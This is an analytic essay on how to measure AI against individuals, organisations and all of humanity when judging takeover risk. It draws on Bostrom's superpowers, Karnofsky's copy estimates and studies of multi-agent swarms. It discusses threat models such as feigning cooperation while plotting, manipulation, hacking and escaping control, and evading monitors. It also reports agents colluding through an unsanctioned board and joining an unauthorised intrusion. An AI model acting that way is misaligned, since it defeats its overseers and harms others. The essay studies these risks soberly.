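Forecasting is one of the few fields in which AI has competed against both individuals and teams. AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest for people and machines run by the forecasting site Metaculus. No AI had won the seasonal contest before, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026). But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the standings for 20 August, which had a bot in first place with two people close behind.

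Metaculus also runs a separate tournament in which ten professional forecasters answer some of the bots' questions. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest round, the professionals as a team beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94 per cent of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

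The statistical tie in the spring round doesn't prove that the teams are equal, because the data were compatible with anything from a professional lead of nearly 5 points to a bot lead of more than 2. But the professionals clearly no longer have a 20-point lead.

The individual results are less favourable to AI here than in the Cup. Four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The two contests have different questions and entrants, and luck affects any ranking of many forecasters. The professionals may also be better than most people who enter the Cup. Even in a field with precise scores, AI beat the best individuals in one contest but not in another held in the same season.

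The word "team" is also misleading. Metaculus's account of the spring round says that a team's forecast is a combination of separate forecasts, usually their median. The members don't divide up the research or argue about the evidence, so the tournament tests how well a group's errors cancel out but not the other advantages of working together. Ten professionals or ten bots that shared their sources might do better than the median of ten separate forecasts.

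Adding more bots helped only up to a point. In the spring, the best bot alone was 4.5 points behind the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots were about 2 points behind. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse. In the summer round, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind because the weaker bots lowered the team's score. Some single bots already work like small groups. GreeneiBot2, the top bot in the spring, runs several research processes in parallel and combines the results of several runs. It is hard to say whether such a system should compete against one person or several.

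On another benchmark, ForecastBench, a single AI may already have matched a group. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that the best models were probably level with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A reader of the institute's earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, had complained that the benchmark was unfair to AI because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. If the July result rests on the same comparison, it is more impressive than parity with one superforecaster.

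Cost and speed also matter to the comparison. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI that is only as accurate as the team can answer far more questions for the same money, and it probably already meets the tenfold speed condition in DeepMind's definition. Such an AI has not yet been shown to be accurate on less familiar kinds of question. Alexander's first example is the conditional forecast, such as how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Anyone planning a long campaign would need many forecasts of that kind.

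### Organisations and takeover

To conclude that an AI meeting this yardstick could take over, we would have to assume that anything that outperforms a large organisation could take control from humanity. As stated, that assumption is false. At any given time, the world's strongest army and best-run company outperform other large organisations, yet none has taken control of humanity.

But organisations have taken control of countries. The East India Company, a British trading firm, came to rule most of India over about a century. By 1803 it had an army of about 260,000, mostly Indian soldiers, and it took advantage of rivalries between Indian states. It took control without being better than Indian society at everything. But the British state backed it, and even then it controlled only one part of the world.

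An ASI in DeepMind's sense would be more formidable than any company. It would outperform every large group of experts at almost everything, including planning wars, breaking into computers and winning people over, and do so ten times as fast. The bridging premise is much more plausible for such a system than for one that only outperforms individuals.

The definition is still weaker than it looks, because its experts work with the technology of 2010, while the people opposing a real ASI would have current technology, including other AIs. Those people would also belong to thousands of organisations rather than one. An AI that solves any single problem better than 20,000 experts might not be able to deal with the armies, police forces and technology companies of a hundred countries at the same time. That depends on how many copies it can run and how well they work together, and the definition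 sets no minimum for either.

An organisation of AI copies could be better than a human one at holding a takeover plot together, an advantage that doesn't show up in its output. People who plan a coup need many others to keep quiet and follow orders, and plots often fail because somebody talks or refuses. If copies of one model all pursued the same objective, as Imas and colleagues think possible, none would have a reason to defect. But they would also share the same flaws, so if defenders found a way to deceive or disable one copy, it might work on all of them.

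## Compared with humanity as a whole: Bostrom's baselines and later definitions

An AI that outperforms any single organisation could still lose to all of them combined. Comparing AI with the whole of humanity avoids this problem, and the best-known version of that comparison comes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). However, the book uses several comparison classes, and its argument about takeover works for only some of them.

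### Several yardsticks in one book

In Bostrom's short definition, a superintelligence is a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his book *Superintelligence*, calls this "provocative but fuzzy". "Humans" could mean average people, the best person in each field, or everyone together.

Bostrom's earlier definitions, including the one from 1998, compare superintelligence with the best individual humans. Bostrom (2009), in an essay also called *Superintelligence*, described a general intelligence that "vastly outperforms the best human brains" in every significant domain. He said it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, since by definition it would be "much better at inventing than we are". That follows from the definition if "we" means any one of us. But people could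 stop inventing only if the AI could replace all inventors together, which is a much stronger claim.

The table gives the main wordings in the 2014 book.

| Term | What the machine must do | Comparison class |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level machine intelligence | Do most professions at least as well as a typical human | A typical human in each job |
| Superintelligence, short definition | Greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains | "Humans", level unstated |
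| Speed superintelligence | Do what a human mind can do, but much faster | One person |
| Collective superintelligence | Vastly outperform any current group or other thinking system in many very general domains | The groups of the early 21st century |
| Quality superintelligence | Do intellectual work that people can't do in practice | The human mind |
| Human baseline | Match a representative adult with modern tools | One adult in 2014 |
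| Civilization baseline | Match the combined intellectual capability of humanity | All of humanity in 2014 |
| Strong superintelligence | Vastly exceed that combined capability | All of humanity in 2014 |
| Superpower | Substantially exceed the rest of civilization at one strategic task | Everyone else at the time |

*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises chapter 3 of Bostrom's book, which distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence only has to outpace one person, while a collective superintelligence has to outperform every group that now exists. If the bar for collectives were lower, humanity would already qualify, and Bostrom remarks that humanity today comes close to being superintelligent by Stone Age standards.

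A speed superintelligence could be well below the civilization baseline, because even an extremely fast mind can do less thinking than humanity as a whole. A mind running around the clock at a million times human speed would work as many hours as 4.4 million full-time employees, or about one in 800 of the world's workers. Unlike those employees, it could finish in a day a chain of reasoning that would take one person 2,700 years, and it would not have to spend time coordinating with colleagues.

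Bostrom argues that each of the three kinds could eventually create the other two, so in the long run they could all do the same things. But how long this takes matters for takeover, because everyone else would be acting in the meantime.

### From one adult to all of humanity

In chapter 4, Bostrom imagines a machine's intelligence rising past the human baseline, then past the civilization baseline, and finally to strong superintelligence. On the way, the machine passes the crossover, the point after which it improves mainly through its own work.

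A useful tool can fall far short of the crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. If employees spent 0.5 per cent of their time searching, the company would save 0.05 per cent of its working time, which would hardly speed up the next improvement.

The crossover compares an AI with the people improving it, perhaps a few thousand, so an AI could pass it long before it rivalled humanity. Lifland and colleagues took METR's November estimate to mean that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. If we simply add the contributions of people and AI, the AI accounted for 0.7 of every 1.7 units of progress, or 41 per cent, and the crossover would come when AI made progress twice as fast.

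Bostrom models the rise with an equation:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is the effort put into improving it, which he calls optimization power, and $R$ is its recalcitrance, or how hard it is to improve. Well past the crossover, $O$ grows roughly in proportion to $I$, because the AI supplies most of the effort. If $R$ stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If $R$ also rises in proportion to $I$, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, intelligence grows only linearly.

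Suppose the civilization baseline is a million times higher than the human baseline. If recalcitrance stayed constant and the AI doubled its intelligence every month, it would get from one to the other in about 20 months. If it started at the same pace but recalcitrance rose along with its intelligence, it would take about 120,000 years.

Bostrom thought that the whole transition to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, rather than decades or centuries. One of his reasons was that a newly human-level AI might quickly read the whole internet and become much more capable. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion objected that an AI would probably have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Language models did develop this way, so this shortcut is no longer available. AI could still improve very fast for other reasons, such as automated research.

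### The six superpowers

Bostrom connects intelligence with power in chapter 6. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's notes on that chapter, lists six tasks that might be particularly important to an AI that wants to control the world.

| Task | How it could help in a takeover |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition |
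| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support, influencing what people do |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure, escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

An AI has a superpower only if it is substantially better at one of these tasks than the rest of global civilization combined. Being a better hacker than any person or intelligence agency is not enough. The AI might not need all six superpowers at the start, because a superpower at AI research could let it build the social skills it lacked.

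The takeover scenario in the book has four phases. Researchers first build an early "seed" AI, which helps to improve itself. It then takes over most of that work and sets off an intelligence explosion. Next it plans in secret while pretending to be cooperative, and finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing everyone who could resist. *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's summary of the chapter, quotes Bostrom as saying that by the end of the second phase "the system is strongly superintelligent". The AI therefore reaches the highest threshold in the book before it starts planning in secret. The lower thresholds matter in this scenario because Bostrom expects an AI that reaches them to keep improving.

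An AI exactly at the civilization baseline would be in a weaker position. It could think as well as all of humanity could in 2014, but people would start out with the armies, the factories and the power supply. The argument for takeover starts to hold somewhere above that baseline, once the AI has a superpower at strategizing or at something it can use to acquire one. The bridging premise is then close to true by definition, because strategizing includes overcoming opposition, and an AI that is much better at this than all its possible opponents together can presumably overcome them.

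Summaries of the argument tend to omit this condition. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university handout that sets out the book's reasoning premise by premise, states the bridging premise that a "seed superintelligence" has the means to bring all resources on Earth, "including humans, under its control". A reader could easily apply that premise to an AI that has just surpassed the best human experts, although the AI in the book's scenario is far more capable than that before it tries to take over.

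In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence might not bring a large gain in power. Bostrom attributes humanity's success to fairly minor changes in the brain since our last common ancestor with the great apes. Davis pointed out that much larger increases in brain size had come earlier in evolution without any such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. Elephants are much cleverer than mice but don't rule over them. This is a good objection to any argument that starts from intelligence alone. It gives us a reason to doubt that more intelligence would produce superpowers, but it doesn't refute the claim about superpowers itself, since Bostrom defines them by what the AI can achieve.

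Bostrom also describes a much lower threshold, the level of ability at which a patient, unified agent with no opponents could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. He thinks humanity's intelligence is already enough for this. By that standard, most of the difficulty of a takeover comes from opponents, and we can learn little from an AI's absolute level of intelligence until we know who would resist it and how well.

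### Whether "intelligence" keeps the same meaning

James Fodor, another critic of the book, argues that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three ways. Sometimes it means the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do, sometimes a single measurable quantity, rather like an IQ score, and sometimes a general skill at prediction and planning.

According to Fodor, the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on switching between these meanings. Under the broad meaning, a superintelligence would be good at designing AI because that is one of the many cognitive tasks people do. But its intelligence can grow exponentially only if intelligence is a single quantity. A wide range of abilities can't be entered into the growth equation as a single number, and a machine that scores high on one scale might still be bad at designing AI.

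Fodor sees a similar switch in the argument about goals. An AI needs a broad range of abilities to have all six superpowers, because skill at planning doesn't by itself make it a good scientist or a persuasive speaker. Bostrom also holds that a superintelligence could have almost any goal, even a pointless one like making paperclips. Fodor finds this plausible for a machine that only predicts and plans, but very unlikely for one that can do everything people do, since people can reflect on morality and question their own aims. He concludes that no single meaning of intelligence makes every step of the argument plausible.

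The best reply is to use the broad meaning throughout and give up the idea of a single scale. Several abilities could improve at once, as long as the AI keeps getting better at AI research and that research also improves its other abilities. *Don't Fear the Reaper* similarly notes that an intelligence explosion requires only the abilities that help to increase intelligence. As for goals, being able to reason about morality doesn't make anyone act morally. Many highly educated people have served terrible causes, including some who wrote well about ethics.

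This reply defends the step from superpowers to takeover, because the superpowers are six separate abilities and Bostrom compares each with the rest of civilization. It is a weaker defense of the growth equation, because without a single scale there may be no particular moment at which an AI passes the civilization baseline. An AI could be ahead of humanity at hacking for years while still far behind at running factories. Anyone who predicts a rapid takeover then needs evidence about how fast each necessary ability will improve.

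### "Smarter than humanity collectively"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, compare AI directly with humanity in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Book Review If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* quotes the main passages. They are concerned about machine intelligence that is "smarter than any living human, smarter than humanity collectively". But in the next paragraph they say we might call AI a superintelligence "once it exceeds every human at almost every mental task". Later they define superintelligence as a mind "much more capable than any human" at almost every kind of prediction and steering (bringing about a chosen outcome), except on problems where people already do about as well as possible.

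Both definitions therefore compare an AI with individuals, although the stated concern is an AI that surpasses everyone together. An AI could meet the first by narrowly outdoing the best person in each field, while the second requires a wide margin over that person. Humanity as a whole might still outmatch an AI that met either definition.

If we take the collective wording as the definition, takeover nearly follows. Yudkowsky and Soares include strategy, invention and scientific discovery among the things the AI would do better, and any human defence would depend on the same abilities. To reach the bridging premise, we then need to assume only that the AI has enough time and enough access to the physical world to use its abilities. Anyone who accepts this but still doubts that AI will be able to take over has to doubt that such a system will be built.

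Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, lists the authors' reasons for thinking that it will. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, they could use AI to automate AI research, and no law of physics prevents machines from surpassing brains. These are good reasons to expect AI to outperform every individual, but weaker evidence that it will outperform humanity as a whole. One description the companies give of their goal is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and even a country of 50 million geniuses would have less than 1 per cent of the world's population. The geniuses would probably think much faster than people, but whether that would be enough depends on numbers that aren't in the description.

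Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war against superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The comparison is fair for an AI that has already built its weapons, but a modern army's weapons took two centuries of industry to develop. Until it has built them, the AI is more like a modern engineer who arrives in 1825 with only her knowledge. She would need years and a great deal of help to make a machine gun, and the cavalry could arrest her long before she finished.

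Kraus makes the related objection that intelligence is not the same as power. AI companies and biology laboratories could improve their security, and cheap AI models could watch more capable ones for signs of plotting. Inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories might also be hard, especially for an AI that is only moderately superhuman. Better security and monitoring could work well against an AI slightly better than the best people, but they are less reassuring against one that is better at finding security holes than all of humanity is at closing them.

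The book's central story doesn't depend on the collective wording. In it, an AI called Sable secretly steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic, and only afterwards improves itself into a true superintelligence. Sable succeeds partly because its developers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects that an AI is behind the pandemic.

Some people who worry about extinction now use "overwhelming superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds humanity as a whole, because many others use "superintelligence" for systems that are good at a range of tasks. The longer term makes it harder to switch comparison classes unnoticed. But whether an AI is overwhelming also depends on people's defences, so the same system might qualify only if people have been careless.

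### Fixed and moving baselines

Humanity's capability keeps rising. According to Bostrom, production in early prehistory took about a million years to grow enough to support another million people at subsistence level. The same growth took two centuries by 5000 BC and 90 minutes by the time he wrote. Much of this growth came from better ideas and tools, though production isn't the same as intellectual capability.

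Even so, Bostrom fixes his baselines at 2014, and the experts in DeepMind's definition have the technology of 2010. A fixed baseline is useful in practice because the target doesn't get harder to reach while researchers work towards it. But an AI that tried to take over would face humanity as it was at the time of the attempt.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how far apart the two comparisons can get. Suppose humanity's combined capability is 1 in the baseline year and doubles every three years as people get better tools, including AI. One AI system starts at 0.01 and becomes ten times as capable every six years.

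| Years after the baseline date | Humanity with its tools | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 16 | 1 |
| 18 | 64 | 10 |
| 30 | 1,024 | 1,000 |

The system reaches the civilization baseline after 12 years, when it is a sixteenth as capable as humanity is by then. After 18 years, it is ten times as capable as the baseline and might count as strongly superintelligent, but humanity is still more than six times as capable as the system. The system roughly matches humanity only after 30 years. The example assumes that the AI systems people use will keep working for them, which they might not.

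A fixed threshold can also put the stages in a strange order. If human researchers keep getting better tools, they may continue to contribute more than half of an AI's improvement for a long time, which delays the crossover. The threshold for strong superintelligence, however, stays at its 2014 level. An AI could therefore become strongly superintelligent while people were still doing most of the work to improve it, and they might then be able to stop its progress by stopping work.

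If a moving baseline for humanity's capability includes every AI that people use, it also includes the AI we are assessing, which would then have to outperform itself and everyone else combined. Bostrom's superpowers avoid this problem because the AI is compared with the rest of civilization. That makes the superpower the book's most useful yardstick for judging whether an AI could take over.

### Mathematics as a test

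Open problems in mathematics come close to a contest between an AI and all of humanity, which nobody can organise directly. When a famous problem has been open for decades, everyone who has tried to solve it has failed, and a solution is new to the whole field.

AI made a lot of progress by this measure in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published that December by the LessWrong user djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The ranking is based on how often papers mention a problem, so it favours those that mathematicians have cared about. Counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying a huge number of cases, made up only a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared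 with a quarter of people's results over the past decade.

The most famous case is the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars since 2000. As Live Science reported in September in *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved it in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The agents worked a total of 880,000 hours, about as long as 440 people working full-time for a year. A large company could employ that many mathematicians, but it couldn't have expected them to solve the problem in a year.

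The agents' share of the credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can occur with no outside force. Terence Tao, another mathematician, described the proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. OpenAI's agents had done something in September that the mathematicians of 2014 could not do, and within three months people working with AI had gone further.

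Mathematics suits AI unusually well. Ten thousand agents can each try a different approach, and the failures use up only computing time. A computer can check whether a proof is correct. The problem doesn't change while the agents work on it, and nearly everything they need to know is in published papers.

War has none of these features. An army rarely gets to attempt the same invasion twice, and after a failed attempt the enemy knows what to expect. Commanders work from reports that may be mistaken or deliberately false. They also need fuel, ammunition and soldiers who will follow orders, and a better plan can only partly make up for a shortage of them.

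In politics, success depends on what other people decide. A plotter cannot prove by calculation that an army's officers will change sides, and may not get another chance after approaching the wrong one. An AI could practise on simulated people, but it would learn how good the simulation was only when it tried to persuade real ones.

Industry is slow for physical reasons, since somebody still has to build and test even a perfectly designed airliner. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly made a similar point against the idea of an intelligence explosion, arguing that faster thinking would not speed up progress much because slower processes would soon hold it back.

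Of Bostrom's six tasks, hacking is probably the most like mathematics. An attacker can practise on a copy of the target's software, make thousands of attempts in private and find out immediately whether one has worked. Success in mathematics is therefore better evidence that AI could outdo humanity at hacking than at strategy or economic production. However, defenders can use the same methods to find flaws before attackers do.

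In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as soon as its training ends. In December 2025, Kraus called the hypothesis "arguably the most important unsolved problem in mathematics". Mathematicians and AI proved it in November 2026. That month, the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

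## Whether outperforming every individual means outperforming everyone together

An AI that outperformed every individual could still lose to people working together. An argument for takeover that starts from such an AI therefore needs further premises, and the usual ones rely on the fact that software is easy to copy. The full argument has five premises:

1. The AI matches or exceeds individual experts.
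2. It can run as very many copies, or very fast ones.
3. The copies coordinate well enough to outproduce human institutions.
4. They can turn greater intellectual output into control of money, machines and force.
5. Defenders cannot draw level in time.

The conclusion depends on all five. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent.

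A definition of AGI or superintelligence can supply some of these premises, but the others are claims about the world.

| Premise | Can a definition supply it? |
|---|---|
| Matches individual experts | Yes, as the higher levels of *Levels of AGI* do |
| Many or fast copies | Speed only, as in DeepMind's tenfold requirement. The number of copies depends on chips, electricity and running costs |
| Good coordination | Yes, if the comparison class is a large group or humanity as a whole |
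| Control of money, machines and force | Only by requiring success at such tasks, as Bostrom's superpowers do |
| Defenders too slow | No. It depends on who the defenders are and what they have |

As before, the more of these premises a definition supplies, the harder it is for an AI to qualify.

### Karnofsky's and Amodei's versions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known version of this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on the blog Cold Takes in 2022. He argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilization using only the internet. We would be right to worry about those people even if none was cleverer than the cleverest people here.

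Karnofsky leaves the question of motive for later and asks whether AI systems would succeed if, "for some weird reason", they coordinated to overthrow humanity. This assumption gives the AIs a common goal, but it doesn't make them efficient, since even people who share a goal can get in each other's way.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, instead pictures a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a 2024 essay listing the properties of what he calls powerful AI, he wrote that the computers that trained it could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work on separate tasks or all work together "in the same way humans would collaborate", according to the part of the list reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei's Vision*. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei put the country's population at 50 million, each "much more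 capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". He thought it might exist by about 2027, though it could take considerably longer.

Amodei's geniuses are far more capable than Karnofsky's AIs, but there are fewer of them. If the geniuses collaborate only as well as people do, their advantage over human organisations must come from skill, speed or numbers. Karnofsky's AIs are no more skilled than people, so his argument relies much more on their numbers.

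### How many copies could run

Karnofsky took his figures from a forecasting report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing a human-level AI would need. He assumed that it would arrive around 2036 and could do anything a person can do while working remotely. He then calculated how many copies could run on the computing power used to train it:

1. Running one copy takes $10^{14}$ operations a second, a tenth of Cotra's central estimate.
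2. Training the system took $10^{30}$ operations in total.
3. The same number of operations could therefore run one copy for $10^{30} / 10^{14} = 10^{16}$ seconds.
4. A year has about $3.15 \times 10^{7}$ seconds, so this is about 317 million years of work by one copy, or 317 million copies working for a year.

Karnofsky rounds this to several hundred million copies, which would be equal to between 5 and 10 per cent of the roughly 5 billion people of working age. He notes that the copies would number more than a thousand times the people at Google or Intel, and more than a hundred times the US armed forces, including reserves.

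The number of copies understates how much work they can do, because copies don't sleep. Running around the clock, 300 million copies work as many hours as 1.3 billion full-time employees.

The result depends heavily on the size of the training run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025) cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations. If a human-level AI took only that much to train and needed as much computing to run as Karnofsky assumes, the same calculation would give about 6,700 copies for a year, enough to staff a medium-sized company. Developers who trained a human-level AI with less computing than Karnofsky expected would start with fewer copies, unless they had a lot of other hardware or the system needed less computing to run.

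*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimated that the computers OpenAI uses to run its models for customers could support tens of millions of "digital workers", but only for the narrow set of tasks that AI could do at the time. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, describes it as speculative. Even if it is ten times too high, OpenAI could run millions of such workers, while Walmart, the world's largest private employer, has about two million staff.

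AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* is more specific about speed. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6 per cent of its computing power. The next table converts these estimates into the number of full-time employees needed to do the same hours of thinking, assuming the copies work around the clock. For Amodei's country, we use ten times human speed, the low end of his range.

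| Estimate | Date | Copies | Speed | Equivalent full-time employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | About 2036 | 300 million | Human | 1.3 billion |
| Denain and colleagues | 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Tens of millions, on narrow tasks |
| AI 2027 | End of 2027 | 1 million | 50 times human | 220 million |
| Amodei | About 2027 | 50 million | 10 times human | 2.2 billion |

The number of digital workers could also grow very fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, while the hardware available for running models grows 2.5-fold. If companies used all of that progress to run more copies, the "AI population" would grow 25-fold a year. At that rate, 30 million digital workers in 2025 would become 750 million in 2026 and nearly 19 billion in 2027, though they would be no more capable than the 2025 models.

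In practice, companies spend much of their new computing power on better models, which can cost more to run. Genewein and colleagues also note that much of it may go to AI research instead of serving models. But the claim about copies doesn't require precise figures. The estimates use different methods and differ by a factor of ten or more, but they all imply an AI workforce larger than any company's. The claim is probably the best supported of the five premises, provided that human-level AI isn't extremely expensive to run.

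### What adding more copies achieves

A workforce of 50 million does less than 50 million times as much as one worker on a shared project. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated how much efficiency is lost in AI "swarms", groups of agents that work on a task together. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 475*, a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well. Each agent therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and since the four worked at the same time, they could in theory finish in half the time.

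More generally, Ord found that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as letting one agent use three to five times as many tokens. In other words, $n$ agents together are equivalent to one agent using $n^{\lambda}$ times as many tokens, where $\lambda$ is between about 0.48 and 0.70. Economists use the same formula for research by people and call $\lambda$ the "stepping on toes" parameter. The table extrapolates Ord's range to much larger teams.

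| Agents working on one task | Worth at the low end of Ord's range | Worth at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 agents' work | 5 agents' work |
| 10,000 | 81 | 625 |
| 1 million | 729 | 15,625 |
| 50 million | About 4,700 | About 240,000 |

Nobody has tested teams of a million agents, so the last two rows only illustrate how losses can add up. They also apply only to a single task. Fifty million agents with fifty million separate jobs could do all of them without interfering with each other. A takeover would involve some work that divides easily, such as persuading many people one at a time, and some that doesn't, such as deciding on a strategy.

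On a shared task, running copies faster helps more than adding copies. Ord estimates that 50 times as many copies would be only 6 to 15 times as useful, but one copy running 50 times as fast could do 50 times as much work on its own. AI 2027's million fast copies could therefore be more useful on a large joint project than 50 million copies running at a fiftieth of the speed, even though both groups would put in the same total hours of work.

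The discount doesn't by itself give people an advantage. Clark says swarms seem to behave much like human teams, so a human organisation of the same size would suffer similar losses. If AIs and people were equally skilled and coordinated equally well, whichever side had more or faster workers would produce more. Ord had hoped that $\lambda$ would be lower for AI, because that would have made an intelligence explosion less likely.

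### Where teams of AI agents fail

AI teams can also fail in ways that a simple discount doesn't capture. Imas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which multi-agent systems failed on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks because agents worked at cross purposes, lost information in handovers or didn't check results properly. In another study from that year, adding agents reduced performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 per cent, and groups that didn't coordinate made errors up to 17.2 times worse. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* also reports losses on some sequential work, but large gains on tasks agents can do in parallel.

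Those results come from older models. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment with newer ones that tested whether agents could share what they knew. Four agents had to make a decision together. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong answer, and only one or a few agents had the facts that pointed to the right one. Most groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of runs, while a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents were right about 85 per cent of the time, though Azhar and Warren don't know why.

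People also do badly at this kind of task, which psychologists devised to study human groups. But the failure matters a lot for a takeover, because an agent that noticed a flaw in the plan would have to convince the others.

Teamwork also adds less when the individual agents are stronger. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training groups of agents, describes a comparison of 260 setups in which coordination helped less as the individual agent improved. It also reports that Anthropic tested teams of up to a hundred Claude Opus 5.5 agents on 24-hour tasks. Larger teams scored higher, but each increase in size helped less than the one before.

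Even the Navier–Stokes proof, which involved 10,000 agents, is weaker evidence of teamwork than it appears. According to *Avalon-M1*, human researchers at OpenAI chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents from one problem to another and passed useful ideas between groups. They never tried a single agent, so nobody knows how much using a group helped. Imas and colleagues report that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents. He gives most of the credit to single agents that can work on a problem for a long time.

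In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that swarms will greatly increase what AI can do. If he is right, most of the advantage of running many copies will come from doing more of the kind of work one copy can already do.

### Where they succeed

Large teams of AI agents can work without a leader. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave groups of GPT-5.6 agents six hours to recreate existing programs from scratch, with no internet access. The agents chose their own subtasks, shared what they had learned and merged their work into one program. On the five hardest programs in the test, one agent passed an average of 19 per cent of the checks, and a team of 128 passed 29 per cent.

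The researchers tried an even larger group on one of the five, a document converter called pandoc:

| Agents | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 128 | 51% |
| 1,024 | 55% |

The last step, an eightfold increase in the number of agents, added only four percentage points. But larger groups also worked faster. A group of 128 had passed 30 per cent of the checks after half an hour, while a group of eight took an hour and a half, and a single agent still hadn't reached 30 per cent after two hours.

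All the agents had the same instructions, but larger groups developed their own divisions of labour. In a group of 32, several agents had already approved a piece of code when another found a case in which it failed. The group withdrew its approval until the code's author had fixed the problem. Agents in a group of 128 chose reviewers with relevant experience and returned to them later. In the group of 1,024, several agents shared each specialised role, so others could take over if one failed.

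This is evidence that copies of one model can do more than work in parallel. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether a uniform group can gain from specialisation, and think that today's groups often gain mainly from parallel work. The agents in *Agensh* did specialise, but the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from specialisation. Their goal was also unusually well defined, because the finished program already existed and the tests showed whether their copy behaved the same way.

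Teams of AI agents may also need less human design than expected. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026), who teaches management, says he used to think people would have to organise these teams much as they organise companies. He now thinks he was wrong and that organising work is "just one more thing AI can learn to do".

The clearest case of agents working together against people's wishes came in July 2026. Without being told to cooperate, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during cybersecurity evaluations communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, according to Imas and colleagues.

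The same incident shows how badly a group of agents can reason. The agents' discussion was based on false beliefs about how the evaluation would grade them, and hundreds of agents acted on those beliefs instead of doing their assigned work. About 500 agents didn't join the intrusion. We don't know how many of them objected, but copies of an AI evidently don't all act alike just because they share the same training.

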